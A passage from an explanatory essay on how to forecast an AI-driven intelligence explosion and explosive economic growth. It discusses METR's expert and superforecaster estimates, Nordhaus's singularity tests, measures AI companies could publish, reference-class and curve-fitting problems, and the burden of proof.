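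METR also asked both groups how likely extreme effects on society were, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for each of four such events, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Telling them to assume that AI progress had sped up threefold or even tenfold raised both groups' estimates by similar proportions, so it didn't close the gap. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to change energy use massively. Superforecasters pointed to physical barriers and human intervention. Even proof of a threefold acceleration would therefore leave most of the argument about its consequences unresolved.

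These figures come from 18 people, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude. They are more useful for choosing which observations to make than for predicting what will happen.

### Nordhaus's tests for the whole economy

If growth is going to explode, the economy should show signs of it beforehand. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed tests based on a simple model. In the model, if machines can easily replace labour (an elasticity of substitution above 1) and information technology keeps improving quickly, owners of machines and software receive a growing share of income. The economy then invests more in its fastest-improving part, and growth rises without limit. In one simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year, growth took about 70 years to go "off the charts".

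Nordhaus defined the singularity as growth above 20% a year, which the simulation reaches when capital receives about 80% of income. A working version of the paper, with US data up to about 2015, gave these results:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily | Unclear, with an elasticity of about 1 |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No, it peaked in the 1950s and was 1% a year in 2000–14 |
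| Capital receives a rising share of income | Yes, but it would reach 80% only in about 2100 |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | No, the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Information technology makes up a rising share of capital | Yes, but the critical level is over a century away |
| Productivity growth speeds up outside information technology | No |

He concluded that the singularity was not near. The two distant dates assume that the shares keep rising at their past rate, an assumption that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion would reject. The results are therefore good evidence that explosive growth hadn't started, but weak evidence about what happens once machines can do research.

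A change from no to yes on any of these tests should make explosive growth seem more likely, but some changes would be stronger evidence than others. An elasticity clearly above 1 would be important because the whole mechanism depends on it. A rising capital share is weaker evidence by itself, since part of the past rise may reflect housing or measurement errors. Productivity growth is the most direct sign, but it can speed up for other reasons. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* explains that companies cut surplus paid hours after a downturn, so output per hour rises without any new technology.

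The most convincing evidence for explosive growth would be faster productivity growth, a rising capital share and faster investment in machines, all appearing together and lasting for years. If AI becomes much more capable for a decade and none of these signs appears, explosive growth will look less likely. Their absence would be only weak evidence about whether AI research itself was accelerating, because AI research is a small part of the economy. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows several indicators based on Nordhaus's list and sets rules for what counts as evidence on each one, which makes the results harder to reinterpret later. The lab warns that even positive readings do not necessarily prove that explosive growth is coming.

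### What AI companies could publish

The best evidence about the AI feedback loop comes from inside AI companies, but people interpret it in opposite ways. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports that some observers see the heavy use of AI in AI research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of earlier software tools. Further reports of heavy use won't settle the disagreement, because both sides expect them.

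Cunningham and colleagues list figures companies could publish that bear more directly on the question. The next table shows these figures and adds the results that should make a self-sustaining acceleration seem more or less likely.

| Measure | More likely if | Less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | It outpaces growth in research effort | It stays the same while research effort soars |
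| Research spending on people, data, experiments and running AI researchers | Progress continues as AI researchers replace people | Experiments take up a growing share although AI labour gets cheaper |
| Share of technical advances that AI produces | The share rises and includes major new methods | AI contributes only minor tuning |
| Research gain from a better model, measured in randomised trials | Each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds more than about 15% | The gain per point stays well below that |
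| Efficiency gains in small and large training runs | Small runs benefit as much as large ones | Only ever larger runs benefit |

The spending figures are needed to interpret the others. Suppose a company spends 10% of its research budget on running AI researchers, and the computing power they use grows 100-fold in a year while every other input triples. Weighted by spending, research effort grows about 4.3-fold. If efficiency still only triples, each unit of effort achieves less than before, and the threshold rises from 15% to about 20% per point. So if a company uses vastly more AI in its research but progress doesn't speed up, that can be evidence against a self-sustaining loop.

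The best way to find out whether chips limit research would be to give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies instead ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. If managers expected little from more researchers alone but a lot from both, millions of AI researchers would probably end up waiting for chips.

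### Which past is the right guide?

Even with perfect data, forecasters have to choose which past cases resemble the future one. This is the reference-class problem, and the choice can change a forecast substantially. For example, Laplace's rule of succession is a standard formula for estimating the chance of an event that hasn't happened yet. If the reference class is a century in which no leading economy sustained growth of 10% a year, the rule gives about a 20% chance that one will do so in the next 25 years, compared with 11% if the reference class is two such centuries.

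Hanson's two changes of growth mode in two million years give far more extreme answers, depending on whether one measures time in years or in doublings of output. At one change per million years, the chance of another in the next 25 years is 1 in 40,000. But each earlier mode lasted for about eight doublings, which take an industrial economy about 120 years, so the next change could already be due.

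Choosing a curve is similarly difficult. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, and another starts the same way but follows an S-curve with a ceiling of one million. After ten years they differ by 0.1%, which is too small to detect in real data. After 25 years the first has passed 33 million, while the second has levelled off just below one million.

Fisher and Severini find this problem in the long dispute between Kurzweil and Modis. Kurzweil says they disagree only about how long the S-curves will take to level off. S-curves can also mislead. In 2005, Modis fitted one to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72% of the population, but in the United States it has reached about 92%. Daron Acemoglu avoided part of the problem by forecasting AI's economic effects only ten years ahead. That is prudent, but it leaves out the period in which superintelligence might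 matter most.

A playful blog post, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026), shows how easily a curve can produce a date. It fits hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress. For four of them, a straight line fits better, and the best-fitting date for the singularity is just the latest one the search allows. Only the number of research papers about "emergent" AI behaviour curves towards a particular date, a Tuesday in 2034, and that number measures researchers' attention, not the ability of machines. A useful test of any such curve is whether the date moves when the search range is widened.

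Output statistics can also miss the change that people care about. A cheap pill that cured dementia would add little more than its price to measured output, and might reduce output by making care homes unnecessary. Nordhaus tested whether uncounted gains from information technology could be hiding an acceleration. If computers were improving faster than the statistics showed, the industries that use them should have appeared unusually productive, but they generally didn't. This test can't detect uncounted gains in goods that people consume directly, such as medicines or free software.

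Physical measures such as energy use avoid the problem of valuing new goods, but they can miss gains in efficiency. Nordhaus calculates that the energy needed for a computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the ENIAC computer of the 1940s. Energy use might therefore not double even in a world that most people would call transformed, and METR's energy questions could then resolve as no. It would be safer to ask about output, energy and particular inventions separately.

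Some answers will come too late. If superintelligence arrived in 2040, forecasters would wait until 2050 for the last answers to the three questions above. Organisers can ask about earlier signs instead, as METR did with month-long projects. But these signs are useful only if they predict the later outcome, and forecasters disagree about whether they do.

### Who has to prove what?

Thorstad argues that the claim needs unusually strong evidence before anyone gives it much credence. He is discussing a strong version, in which AI improves itself at an exponential or hyperbolic rate until it exceeds people by as much as people exceed mice. In one model by Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad calls such claims extraordinary, meaning that they start with a low probability. He says they need more support than a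 few suggestive considerations or a demonstration that such growth is physically possible.

Probability theory makes this demand precise. Someone who initially gives the claim a 1% chance of being true needs evidence 99 times as likely if it is true as if it is false to reach 50%. From 10%, evidence nine times as likely is enough. Much of the dispute is therefore about which initial probability is reasonable.

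Supporters of the claim reply that the usual starting point, that growth will continue at about its present rate, is also an assumption. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* examines whether economics gives strong reasons to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100, and concludes that it gives no good reason to dismiss the possibility that AI will drive explosive growth this century. Steady growth has so far depended on ever more research effort, which can't keep rising indefinitely if people do all the research. Constant growth also has to end eventually, because 2% a year for 10,000 years would multiply output by 10⁸⁶, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

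This is a good reply to anyone who treats 3% growth as the neutral default, because that assumption needs support too. But growth could instead slow down, as population growth did, and the reply offers no evidence that an explosion is more likely than a slowdown.

The burden of proof should also depend on the strength of the claim. Fisher and Severini emphasise how much people have to prove if they call a transformation inevitable, but calling it likely requires less proof. Thorstad distinguishes the hypothesis he attacks from weaker economic claims, which he considers contentious but worth taking seriously. A tripling in the speed of AI progress is a much smaller claim than growth that continues until machines are as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. The superforecasters in METR's pilot gave the tripling an 8% chance. To reach even odds, they would need evidence that is about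 12 times as likely if the tripling is coming as if it isn't.
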